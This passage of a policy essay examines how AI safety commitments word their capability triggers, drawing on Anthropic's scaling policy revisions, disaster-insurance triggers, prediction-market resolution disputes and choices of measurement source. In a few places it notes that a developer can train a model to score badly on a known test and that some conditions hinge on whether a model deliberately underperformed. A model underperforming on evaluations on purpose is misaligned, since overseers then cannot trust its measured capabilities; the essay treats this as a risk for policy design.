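In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the new wording a "clarification" and said that its past reasons for finding a model below the threshold would still hold. Mowshowitz replied that the new threshold was "strictly harder" to cross and that the company was weakening its policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critical post, made the same complaint. The critics are right that this was more than a clarification, since a model could give significant help without replacing a specialist. But the new threshold is easier to cross in one respect, because it requires damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one required far more. When a company replaces one standard with another, outsiders often cannot tell which is stricter until a model meets only one of them.

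Anthropic does use exact figures when it applies the threshold, but they don't determine the outcome by themselves. On two long test tasks, for example, it treated a score above 0.80 as a sign of notable ability, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. The company then made an overall judgment, based mainly on a stronger model not having crossed the threshold for novel weapons. For weapons that are not novel, it applies the safeguards anyway. According to the system card, whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the precautions are in place. Adopting precautions early is a practical way to avoid a dispute over "significantly", provided they are not too burdensome.

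### Exact triggers in disaster insurance

Some disaster insurance pays based on a measurement instead of a loss. The insurer looks up a pressure reading, a death toll or an estimate from satellite data, and pays if the figure passes a set threshold, without inspecting the damage. Governments buy this cover because it can pay quickly and leaves little to argue about. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the measurement does not match the harm, so that the policy pays nothing after a disaster or pays when there was none.

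| Event | Trigger | Harm | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Beryl, Jamaica, 2024 | Central pressure below set levels in zones around the island | Roughly $200 million in damage, on an early government estimate | None from the bond |
| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, 2025 | The same | About $8.8 billion in physical damage | The full $150 million |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–20 | Minimum death toll, including at least 20 deaths in a second country | More than 2,200 deaths | None from the bonds |
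| COVID-19, 2020 | Twelve weeks of outbreak, minimum deaths, spread between countries, continuing growth | More than 100,000 deaths by the time the trigger was met | About $196 million |
| Drought, Malawi, 2016 | Number of people affected, as estimated by a model from satellite rainfall data | About 6.5 million people short of food | None at first, then $8.1 million |

Jamaica's catastrophe bond, which the World Bank issued in 2024, worked as written for both Hurricane Beryl and Hurricane Melissa. Beryl passed close to the south coast as a Category 4 hurricane, but its pressure was not low enough in the zones it crossed to trigger a payout. Melissa came ashore in October 2025 at about 892 millibars, one of the lowest pressures ever recorded at landfall in the Atlantic, and the World Bank confirmed the full payout within two weeks. The Beryl result angered many people. Measurement was partly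 at fault, but the complaint was mainly about where the threshold was set. Jamaica had bought the bond for extreme storms and had other cover for lesser ones, including a regional insurance pool that paid it about $27 million after Beryl.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were meant to insure against outbreaks that spread across borders, which their designers defined as twenty deaths in a second country. Ebola killed thousands in Congo but only a handful of people in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing, although a separate cash fund in the same scheme did pay. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a twelve-week wait and a test of whether the outbreak was still growing delayed the payout until after mid-April 2020, although the World Health Organization had declared an emergency in January. Each condition had a reason, such as sparing investors from paying for small outbreaks, but together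 they ensured that money meant for an early response would come late.

In Malawi, the exact figure rested on a mistaken assumption. The government had paid nearly $5 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. Malawi declared a national emergency in April 2016, but the agency's model estimated that the drought had affected only about 21,000 people. Investigators found that the model assumed farmers were growing a slow-maturing maize, when many had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and agreed in November to pay $8.1 million. This was fairer than holding Malawi to the first figure, but it took months of negotiation, and the government had bought the contract for its speed and certainty.

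These cases support using exact triggers to avoid disputes over whether a condition has been met. Hardly anyone disputed whether Beryl had triggered the bond or whether Ebola deaths in Uganda had reached the threshold. The Malawi dispute arose because the trigger was a model's output rather than a direct measurement. A safety framework that relies on a proxy, such as training compute, takes on the same basis risk. The risk is worse for AI because a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known test, whereas nobody can change a hurricane's pressure to avoid a payout.

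### Anthropic's fixed tests and their replacement

Anthropic's policy began with an exact rule. The first version, from September 2023, treated a model as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own if it had a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. In the detailed test, which IAPS quoted, a model had to pass at least half the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. Without those details, "aggregate success rate" could also have meant success in half of all attempts, which is much harder to meet. IAPS objected that the test was hard to relate to any level of risk to society.

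In October 2024 Anthropic came to a similar view and decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first chosen, would not require its next tier of safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing. Across the policy, it also replaced prespecified tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Staff had to set out the likely routes to harm, test the model against them, show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get dangerous results, and forecast how much further training might add. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then judged the case. If it failed, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it dropped prespecified tests partly because its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each set in advance had become unworkable.

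A reader commenting on Anthropic's post about the change, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. The commenter called this "almost maximally flexible" and wanted Anthropic to admit that it had weakened the policy.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the old policy gives the objection some support. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had replaced the listed placeholder tasks without updating the policy, and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. None of these lapses was very serious, but the company could identify them only because the policy contained a three-month interval, a list of tasks and similar details, which a general requirement to make a compelling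 case would lack.

The affirmative case also made the standard stricter in one way. Anthropic had to show that a model was safe, and doubt counted against release, whereas under a fixed test a dangerous model that happened to fail the listed tasks would have been treated as safe. The protection depended on how honestly the company applied words such as "compelling", and applying them became harder as the models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

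Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company dropped both that threshold and the accompanying promise of an affirmative case. It replaced them with a non-binding recommendation that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold. The company also dropped its general commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

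Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they think it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since reaching one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This problem is real, and it comes from attaching such consequences to a general standard. A company can put off declaring that a model gives "significant" help much more easily than it can put off declaring that a model passed eleven tasks out of twenty, though with an exact rule it would be tempted to change the rule.

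The reply that fixed tests measured the wrong thing justifies replacing a bad test with a better one, and perhaps letting somebody other than the board do so quickly. But in 2024 outsiders lost the ability to read a published result and know what the company now had to do, and a "strong argument" does not restore it. The current policy still contains some exact terms. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and says that at least 200 employees will see it unredacted. The exact numbers that remain are mostly in procedures, which the company controls, and they have largely disappeared from the conditions about what its models can do.

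### An exact early trigger with a general backstop

A drafter can combine a rule and a standard in the same condition so that each covers the other's main weakness. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this in specifying when a model needed full testing. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Another was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in getting results from a model, tracked by calendar time because the company had no better measure. The officer in charge could also order full testing at any time, but could not cancel a required test.

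The six-month trigger was the better of the two exact triggers because anyone can count six months. The other relied on effective compute, and Anthropic admitted that measuring this was an open research question and that it might change the metric. The current version of the policy returns to a general standard, calling for a separate risk analysis when the company decides that a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter precautions below its threshold for automated research, but it has not added any.

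For the invented hacking commitment, a combined condition might read: "The condition is met if the model breaks into three or more of the twenty programs, or if the institute finds, on any other evidence, that the model could cause comparable harm. A score below three is not evidence against such a finding." The second clause covers a model that breaks into none of the twenty programs but is very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. The last sentence is there because lawyers often argue that general words after a specific item cover only things of the same kind, or that a party who passes the specific test has done all the contract requires.

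The backstop does not address false alarms, such as the one triggered by the model that had memorised leaked attacks. The simplest remedy is to attach a modest consequence to the exact trigger. If a score of three leads to a month of further tests and a delay in release, the developer can tolerate an occasional mistake, and the drafter can set the line low enough to give early warning. The expensive precautions can then depend on what those tests find. Malawi's insurance lacked this second stage. The agency eventually re-examined its own figure, but the money came long after the emergency began. A clause that set a date for that review and specified what evidence could overturn the figure might have saved several months.

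People will still argue about the general standard, but only over models that score below the threshold. The developer will already have taken the first precaution for every model above it. This works only while the early trigger is up to date. Once every new model breaks into three programs, the score no longer distinguishes between models, and the commitment depends entirely on the words "comparable harm".

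## Disputed forecasting questions and prediction markets

Forecasting sites regularly write exact conditions about the future, then have to settle them for people who care about the answer. On a prediction market, traders buy "yes" and "no" contracts about an event. A contract for the right answer pays a dollar, so a price of 28 cents implies a chance of about 28%. On Metaculus, where nobody trades, people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. When a site reads its own question strictly, some people lose money or points, and their complaints are a useful record of which wording leads to disputes.

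### The parts of a forecasting question

A question has a headline, resolution criteria that define each answer, fine print for unusual cases, a source for the facts, and a closing date for forecasts or trades. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The new question will have an answer as long as somebody still publishes the report, though it is no longer about collapse.

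Most people read a market's headline, but its criteria decide the result. The American exchange Kalshi uses a template called *LEAVEOFFICE* for markets on whether a named person will leave a post. Under this template, a contract pays "yes" if the person announces that they will leave within a year, even if they are still in office when the market closes. It does not pay "yes" if they die. Someone who had read only the headline would probably get both cases wrong.

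The template does exclude medical leave and suspensions, and it lists sixteen news organisations whose reports count, along with the person, their employer and official government websites. It does not rank these sources, so a drafter could still ask what happens if the employer denies what a newspaper reports.

### How Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi settle questions

At Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve public questions. Besides resolving a question "yes" or "no", they can resolve it as "Ambiguous" or annul it, and in either case nobody gets a score. They use "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, for example because news reports conflict or an expected dataset never appears. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is not, either because its author overlooked an outcome or because an assumption behind it turned out to be false. A question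 with ambiguous wording is therefore annulled, not resolved as "Ambiguous". Until April 2023 the site used one label for both. The distinction helps drafters because better wording would have prevented an annulment but might not have prevented an "Ambiguous" resolution.

Metaculus may also annul a question that could realistically resolve "yes" but not "no". A capability trigger can have the opposite problem. If it requires conclusive proof that a model can help build a weapon, and nobody can run the experiment needed to prove it, the only realistic findings are "no" and "unclear".

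If someone spots a problem while a question is open, the administrators can clarify the question, preferably early and without changing its meaning much. They demand stronger evidence for complaints about wording that are first raised after the question closes. This gives forecasters a reason to report an ambiguity before they know which reading would benefit them.

Polymarket, the largest cryptocurrency-based prediction market, leaves most resolution decisions to its users. According to Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone else then has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if someone challenges that too, the question goes to holders of UMA, the token of a separate company's dispute system. They debate on Discord for a day or two and then vote over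 about two days, so a disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, they can choose "yes", "no", "too early" or an even split.

Polymarket doesn't need any of this for its simplest markets, such as those on whether bitcoin will rise over a given hour. Software compares two average prices from one data feed, and the rules count a tie as "up". But few events people want to bet on have such a feed.

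Kalshi decides how its own markets resolve. Its staff normally make the ruling, but a committee of its board can make a binding one in hard cases, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If Kalshi considers a market unresolvable, it can pay everyone at the last traded price. DeFi Rate found no independent body to which a trader could appeal, though Kalshi is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency, and files its contract terms there.

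### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style throughout the war and had said in February that he would wear a suit when it ended. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word he used for "suit" can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit.

Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules of a market that would resolve to "yes" if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped" wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules excluded AI-generated and edited images but did not define a suit.

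On 24 June Zelensky came to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a buttoned shirt and black trousers. Several headlines called this a suit, and so did a community-run Polymarket account, as 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported. Traders on the "yes" side argued that these descriptions settled the question. One UMA community member, quoted by DL News, said the criteria depended on the media's opinion rather than the traders' own: "they ask if the media believes it is a suit." The other side had a precedent from May, when UMA resolved the same question as "no" for a similar outfit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

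Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that the token holders voted three times, with about 93% of the votes going against "yes" each time. The market resolved to "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. More than 57% of that trading took place in the last six days, when the question should already have had an answer. The $242 million counts every purchase and sale, so the amount that changed hands when the market resolved was smaller.

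By November, Polymarket had supplied the missing definition in a new market, whose rules defined a "suit and tie" as a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, according to Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*. The rules also excluded formal military clothes that Zelensky had worn before and linked to a picture of them. Showing the borderline case was a good idea, and an AI developer could do the same for its safety framework by publishing a test transcript that falls just short of the threshold.

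The definition left another problem unsolved. The "yes" traders thought the market depended on what the press called the outfit, while their opponents treated press reports only as evidence of what he had worn. Metaculus warns that some questions are about what a source publishes, while others are about the truth and use the source as an acceptable approximation, and that often nobody can tell which the question writer meant. A commitment that applies "if METR reports that the model can replace a specialist" depends on METR's report. One that applies "if the model can replace a specialist, according to METR's tests" lets the developer accept the test results but argue that METR has misread them.

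### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

Polymarket also ran a market on whether Donald Trump would secure an agreement on Ukraine's rare earth minerals by the end of March 2025. It resolved to "yes" on 25 March, although neither government had confirmed a deal. About $7 million was at stake, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*.

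"Agreement" can mean a signed document, or only that both sides have accepted the idea. Polymarket added the word "signed" to the headline of a later market, on whether the two countries would have a deal "signed before June". Orrery lists that market as a "yes".

The wording was probably a smaller problem than the concentration of voting power. CryptoSlate reported an allegation that a single holder had used three wallets to cast five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* also blamed a large holder for the result. Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users", but did not refund them. If the allegation is true, the word "signed" would have made the vote harder to defend but would not have prevented it. Precise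 wording constrains a resolver only if someone can overrule a decision that ignores it.

### Whether a raid was an invasion

On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas and took him out of the country. Trump then said the United States would "run" Venezuela. Polymarket had a market on whether the US would invade. Its criterion, as quoted by Slashdot, required an American offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Traders had bet more than $10.5 million, most of it on the question with a 31 January deadline.

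Those who had bet on "yes" thought that removing the president and announcing that America would run the country counted as an invasion. Polymarket clarified that Trump's remark about running the country, made while he referred to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not by itself turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. Quartz reports that the price of "yes" then fell below five cents on the dollar.

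Polymarket probably had the better reading. The phrase about control had been in the criteria from the start, and soldiers who leave within hours have not obviously tried to control territory. But "any portion" is very broad, and the president's words were evidence of intent. The clarification also applied the rule to the raid rather than just explaining it, and the fall in price suggests that traders thought the matter was decided before any token holder had voted. OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar effect, because in both cases the drafter chose between two readings when it already knew which model or event the choice would affect.

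The missing words would replace intention with something observable, such as American troops holding a town or a port for 72 hours. A related Polymarket contract depended only on whether US forces would be in Venezuela, and it resolved to "yes". Safety frameworks have the same problem whenever a condition refers to a model's intentions, such as whether it deliberately did badly on a test.

Fortune (2026) reports on a soldier accused of betting with classified knowledge of the mission, which he had helped to plan. He bet "yes" on both contracts, the one about US forces and the one about an invasion. If the accusation is right, he was about as close as a trader can get to the decision analysts' clairvoyant, but he still could not know how Polymarket would classify the raid.

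### Khamenei's death and the fine print

In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with several deadlines. According to the summary on the trading page, the market with the earliest deadline would resolve to "yes" if Khamenei "leaves office before March 1, 2026". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed him.

The full rules had an exception for a leader who left "solely because they have died", in which case Kalshi would pay both sides at the last price before the death. The exchange says it does not offer markets that settle on death because it doesn't want people to profit from a death. It paused trading at about 3 p.m. New York time and announced that night that it would apply the exception.

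Two traders, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, sued in March. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they argue that they relied on the summary, that it did not mention death, and that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. On 1 March, before the lawsuit, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had told angry traders that the exception had been in the published rules from the start. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, found that it was also in the terms filed with the regulator. The dispute is therefore more about whether the exception binds people who saw only the summary than about what it means. According to the complaint, Kalshi later described its earlier disclosures as "grammatically ambiguous". The complaint puts total trading across all the deadlines at about $54 million, while Breen gives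 $21.7 million for the contract.

The summary lacked only the words "for any reason other than death". The exception also needed more detail, because a price "prior to the death" depends on the time of death, which is hard to establish after an air strike. Kalshi used prices from one minute before the strikes began, according to Particle's *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute*, but the plaintiffs say that nothing shown to users had defined this method. On 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment that adds the exception to its general rulebook and lets it halt trading when it reasonably believes a death is imminent.

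Other platforms had asked about the same man in different words, and Breen compared them.

| Platform | What it asked | How it treated his death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Would he be out before 1 March, or before later dates? | As an exception | Payment at the last price before the death |
| PredictIt | Would he "resign from, be removed from, leave, or otherwise vacate" office by 1 May? | As vacating office | Yes |
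| Gemini | Would he remain in office through 31 March, or through later dates? | As not remaining | No |
| Polymarket | Would he be out by 28 February? | As being out | Dispute over the date |

Gemini's version is the neatest because it asked whether the leader would remain, so it did not have to list the ways a leader can leave. A safety drafter can sometimes reverse a condition in the same way. For example, "The safeguards stay in place unless the institute finds that the model breaks into fewer than three programs" covers crashes, missing logs and refusals to test without naming any of them.

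### The date of an event and the date of the news

Polymarket's market asked whether Khamenei would be out by 28 February, and its source was again "a consensus of credible reporting". He died that day. Everybody accepted that death counted as leaving office. But according to Breen, some traders said that the reports published that day were enough, while others said that no consensus had formed before the deadline. More than $115 million had gone into the market since mid-January. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March that nobody on either side had been paid.

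A similar dispute followed a few months later over MicroStrategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin. The company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but Polymarket said the confirmation came after the market's deadline. According to Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute*, one trader objected that the rules had not made clear that a sale had to be confirmed by then.

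Neither market's rules specified whether the event, the report or both had to come before the deadline. Polymarket's suit market did specify this, requiring images "taken and released" within its dates. Kalshi handles the problem better in its template for people leaving office. The departure or announcement has to come before the stated date, but the sources have up to a week after that date to report it, and any later revisions don't count.

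The invented hacking commitment has the same flaw as the Khamenei market, because its thirty-day limit applies to the institute's report as well as to the break-ins. If the institute's staff need until day 31 to check the third break-in, a developer could say that the condition was never met, whatever the model did. The commitment should apply the thirty-day limit only to the testing and set a separate deadline for the report.

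### How often questions fail

Disputes over hundreds of millions of dollars are weak evidence of how often wording fails, because most markets attract far less attention. But wording also fails when nobody is trying to profit from its ambiguity. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as "regularly", and they needed an arbiter.

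The best available rates of unclear and wrongly resolved questions come from a research team whose system uses language models to write forecasting questions and later resolve them. The team estimated that 96% of about 1,500 questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher share than it estimated for Metaculus. The system resolved about 95% of questions correctly. If these two kinds of failure are independent, roughly 9% of the questions were either unclear or wrongly resolved (1 − 0.96 × 0.95).

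Even 96% would be uncomfortable for a safety framework. If a framework has twenty trigger conditions and each has a 96% chance of being clear, the chance that all twenty are clear is 0.96^20, or about 44%. The real chance is probably lower, because "functionally substitute for scarce expertise" is harder to define precisely than the price of oil. The estimates also come from the people who built the system, and a reviewer who finds a question unambiguous has less reason to look for a second reading than a trader about to lose money.

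Drafters could also use language models to check a trigger's wording with little effort. They could give several models the draft trigger and a set of invented test results, ask each for a ruling, and look at the cases where the rulings differ. Those cases would show where the wording needs work. Agreement would not prove that the wording is clear, because the models may share a bias toward one reading.

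### Why a safety commitment cannot be cancelled

If-then commitments are most comparable to prediction markets in their wording. A company's capability level is like a headline, and people remember "High" or "Critical" long after they have forgotten the footnotes. OpenAI put its disputed condition about autonomy in a neighbouring column of its table, much as Kalshi left its exception for death out of the summary.

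The comparison fails when a question cannot be resolved. Suppose a fault destroys half the logs from the hacking test, and nobody can tell whether the model broke into two programs or four. Metaculus would resolve such a question as Ambiguous, and the forecasters' scores would not change. Kalshi would pay traders at the last price. But if the institute declares the commitment void, the developer releases the model, just as it would have if the institute had found that the condition was not met. The drafter therefore has to say beforehand which precautions apply when no finding is possible.

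Even in a market, cancelling isn't always fair. Kalshi said it spent $2.2 million on complaints about the Khamenei market, and Mansour said no trader was left with a loss after the reimbursements, though some traders disagreed. Gliksman paid about $100 for 1,451 contracts, which would have been worth $1,451 if the market had resolved to "yes". A $100 refund would not give him what he thought he had bought. The public is in a similar position with a safety commitment, but it has no stake to recover and relies entirely on the promised precaution.

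Polymarket's voters can also split the payout evenly when they cannot decide. When a trigger is disputed, a developer can to some extent take partial precautions, for example by releasing a model only to vetted customers while testing continues. But the developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on that compromise in the week of a launch, so the commitment would have to specify it in advance.

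Safety frameworks also differ from prediction markets in who controls the evidence. A developer decides when and how thoroughly to test its model, and usually holds the results, whereas nobody trading on the suit market could choose Zelensky's clothes, and everyone could look at the photographs. Trading on secret knowledge of an operation one helped to plan can lead to criminal charges, but in a safety framework the party with the secret knowledge often decides whether a trigger condition has been met.

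Forecasting sites can also avoid hard subjects. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. For the most important questions, it names a person or group in advance as a Resolution Council. A developer can't leave biological weapons out of its framework just because the question is hard to settle, so nearly every condition in the framework is the kind of important question for which Metaculus makes exceptions.

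A prediction site gets many chances to improve its wording, but a safety commitment might get its first real test from a model that is actually dangerous. After a dispute in July over what counts as a suit, Polymarket had a definition with a picture by November. Drafters of safety commitments can partly make up for having fewer chances by testing their triggers on older models whose results are already known. Metaculus lets any user set up a private question and invite up to 19 others. That is enough for a developer and several of its critics to forecast how a draft trigger would resolve for last year's model, and to find out before the next model whether they interpret the trigger the same way.

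## Choosing the measurement source

The measurement source is the test, count or index whose result settles whether a trigger condition has been met. Even if everyone reads the trigger the same way, it can fail because of its source. The publisher may change a test or stop running it, the answers may leak, or the developer may be the only one who can see the result.

### What a source has to offer

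A good source provides a measurement that tracks the danger. Jamaica's catastrophe bond used air pressure, which tracked it fairly well because lower pressure means a stronger storm. The remaining mismatch between the measurement and the danger is called basis risk. Few measurements of AI are linked so directly to harm.

The source should also be independent of the party bound by the commitment, which is hard to arrange when that party holds the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them. A trigger tied to those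 conclusions would resolve, but critics could not check the reasoning behind them.

The result also has to arrive before the decision that depends on it. A study that takes four months is little use to a developer that releases a model every six weeks, unless the developer agrees to wait for it.

Companies normally want high benchmark scores because they advertise them, but a company wants a low score when a high one would trigger an expensive precaution. A drafter can counter this motive by choosing a benchmark that customers also look at, since a developer that made its model do badly on it would look worse than its competitors. This doesn't help with tests of bioweapons knowledge, because no company advertises a high score on those.

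Finally, the source must still exist and mean the same thing when someone applies it. A commitment a company publishes now may have to cover models from 2028.

### What to fix in writing

A trigger condition needs to specify the tasks, the test conditions and the grading, because a benchmark's name alone does not identify a measurement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for research on AI testing, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model, including all three.

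In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The test's publisher, ARC Prize, verified the run. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a commitment applied to any model that "scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3", the first result would meet the condition and the second would not, and each side in a dispute could cite ARC Prize.

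For a trigger about danger, the higher score usually matters more, because an attacker would adapt the setup too. The exception is a setup that contains hints about the particular tasks, since the score then partly reflects the engineers' work. A drafter can require the standard setup as a minimum and count the best score from any setup without such hints. This also keeps the elicitation methods current, whereas a fixed setup would soon be outdated for new models.

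The number of attempts can change the result just as much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a program each time it tries. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. The invented hacking commitment allows fifty attempts per program but does not specify how many have to succeed. It should state that one is enough, or the developer could argue that a model that succeeded twice in fifty attempts had not really broken in.

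Limits on attempts and tools may even have affected whether AI progress appeared to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The fourth, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which Epoch AI offers as a possible explanation, though the index also had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models. The outcome of a bet on whether AI progress was speeding up would have depended on which index the bet used.

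A trigger should also specify the scoring rules, including whether 89.6% rounds up to 90%. It should name the version of the test too, because publishers correct and extend their tests. Epoch AI, for example, specifies that it used version 1.1 of METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete.

The condition also needs a rule for corrections to the published measurement. Kalshi ignores revisions that come after its deadline, which suits a bet that has to be settled. In a safety commitment, an upward correction means the model is more capable than people believed, so the correction should count from the day the publisher announces it. It should not make the earlier release a breach.

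### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models, researchers often estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of words that the model reads). A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

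The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same 10^26 threshold for reports to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The model in the example is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

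Training compute is a useful source because a developer can calculate it before training starts, which leaves time to prepare the precautions, and because the model cannot lower it by doing badly on purpose. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the link between the two keeps weakening. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the compute needed the year before. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it.

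In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published some data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that this was far below outside estimates. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training done after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter on that post noted that because the claim covers only "most" models, the company's largest ones could have used more.

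By these figures, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California's definition, though the law still covers a company that has trained even one larger model. The disclosure also shows that compute is a less independent measure than it seems, because outsiders had estimated the figures wrongly and only the company had the records to correct them.

A drafter who uses compute anyway has to specify what counts toward the total. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. If a developer trains a small model on data generated by a larger one, leaving out that compute can understate how much went into the smaller model.

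The EU AI Act makes sensible use of training compute, which is a weak proxy for risk. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence. Compute therefore serves as an early trigger, while the classification ultimately depends on a general standard of systemic risk.

### Benchmarks that wear out

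SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, was once a leading test of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so although anyone could still run the benchmark and report a score, a trigger set at 80% could fire too early for one model and too late for another.

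Other tests stop being useful because models reach the highest scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems scored about 20% in 2024. Fifteen months later the test was saturated, meaning that scores could hardly rise further. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half as long. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, and by November one had a perfect score on the adapted setup.

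A trigger threshold can also be higher than the source is able to measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 40 hours, METR could not have said whether the model met it.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, which does not depend on any list of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token in a text. Models learn to do this from a huge amount of text during pretraining, before they learn to follow instructions or solve problems.

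Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. The perplexity, which is lower for better models, is e^1.39, or about 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

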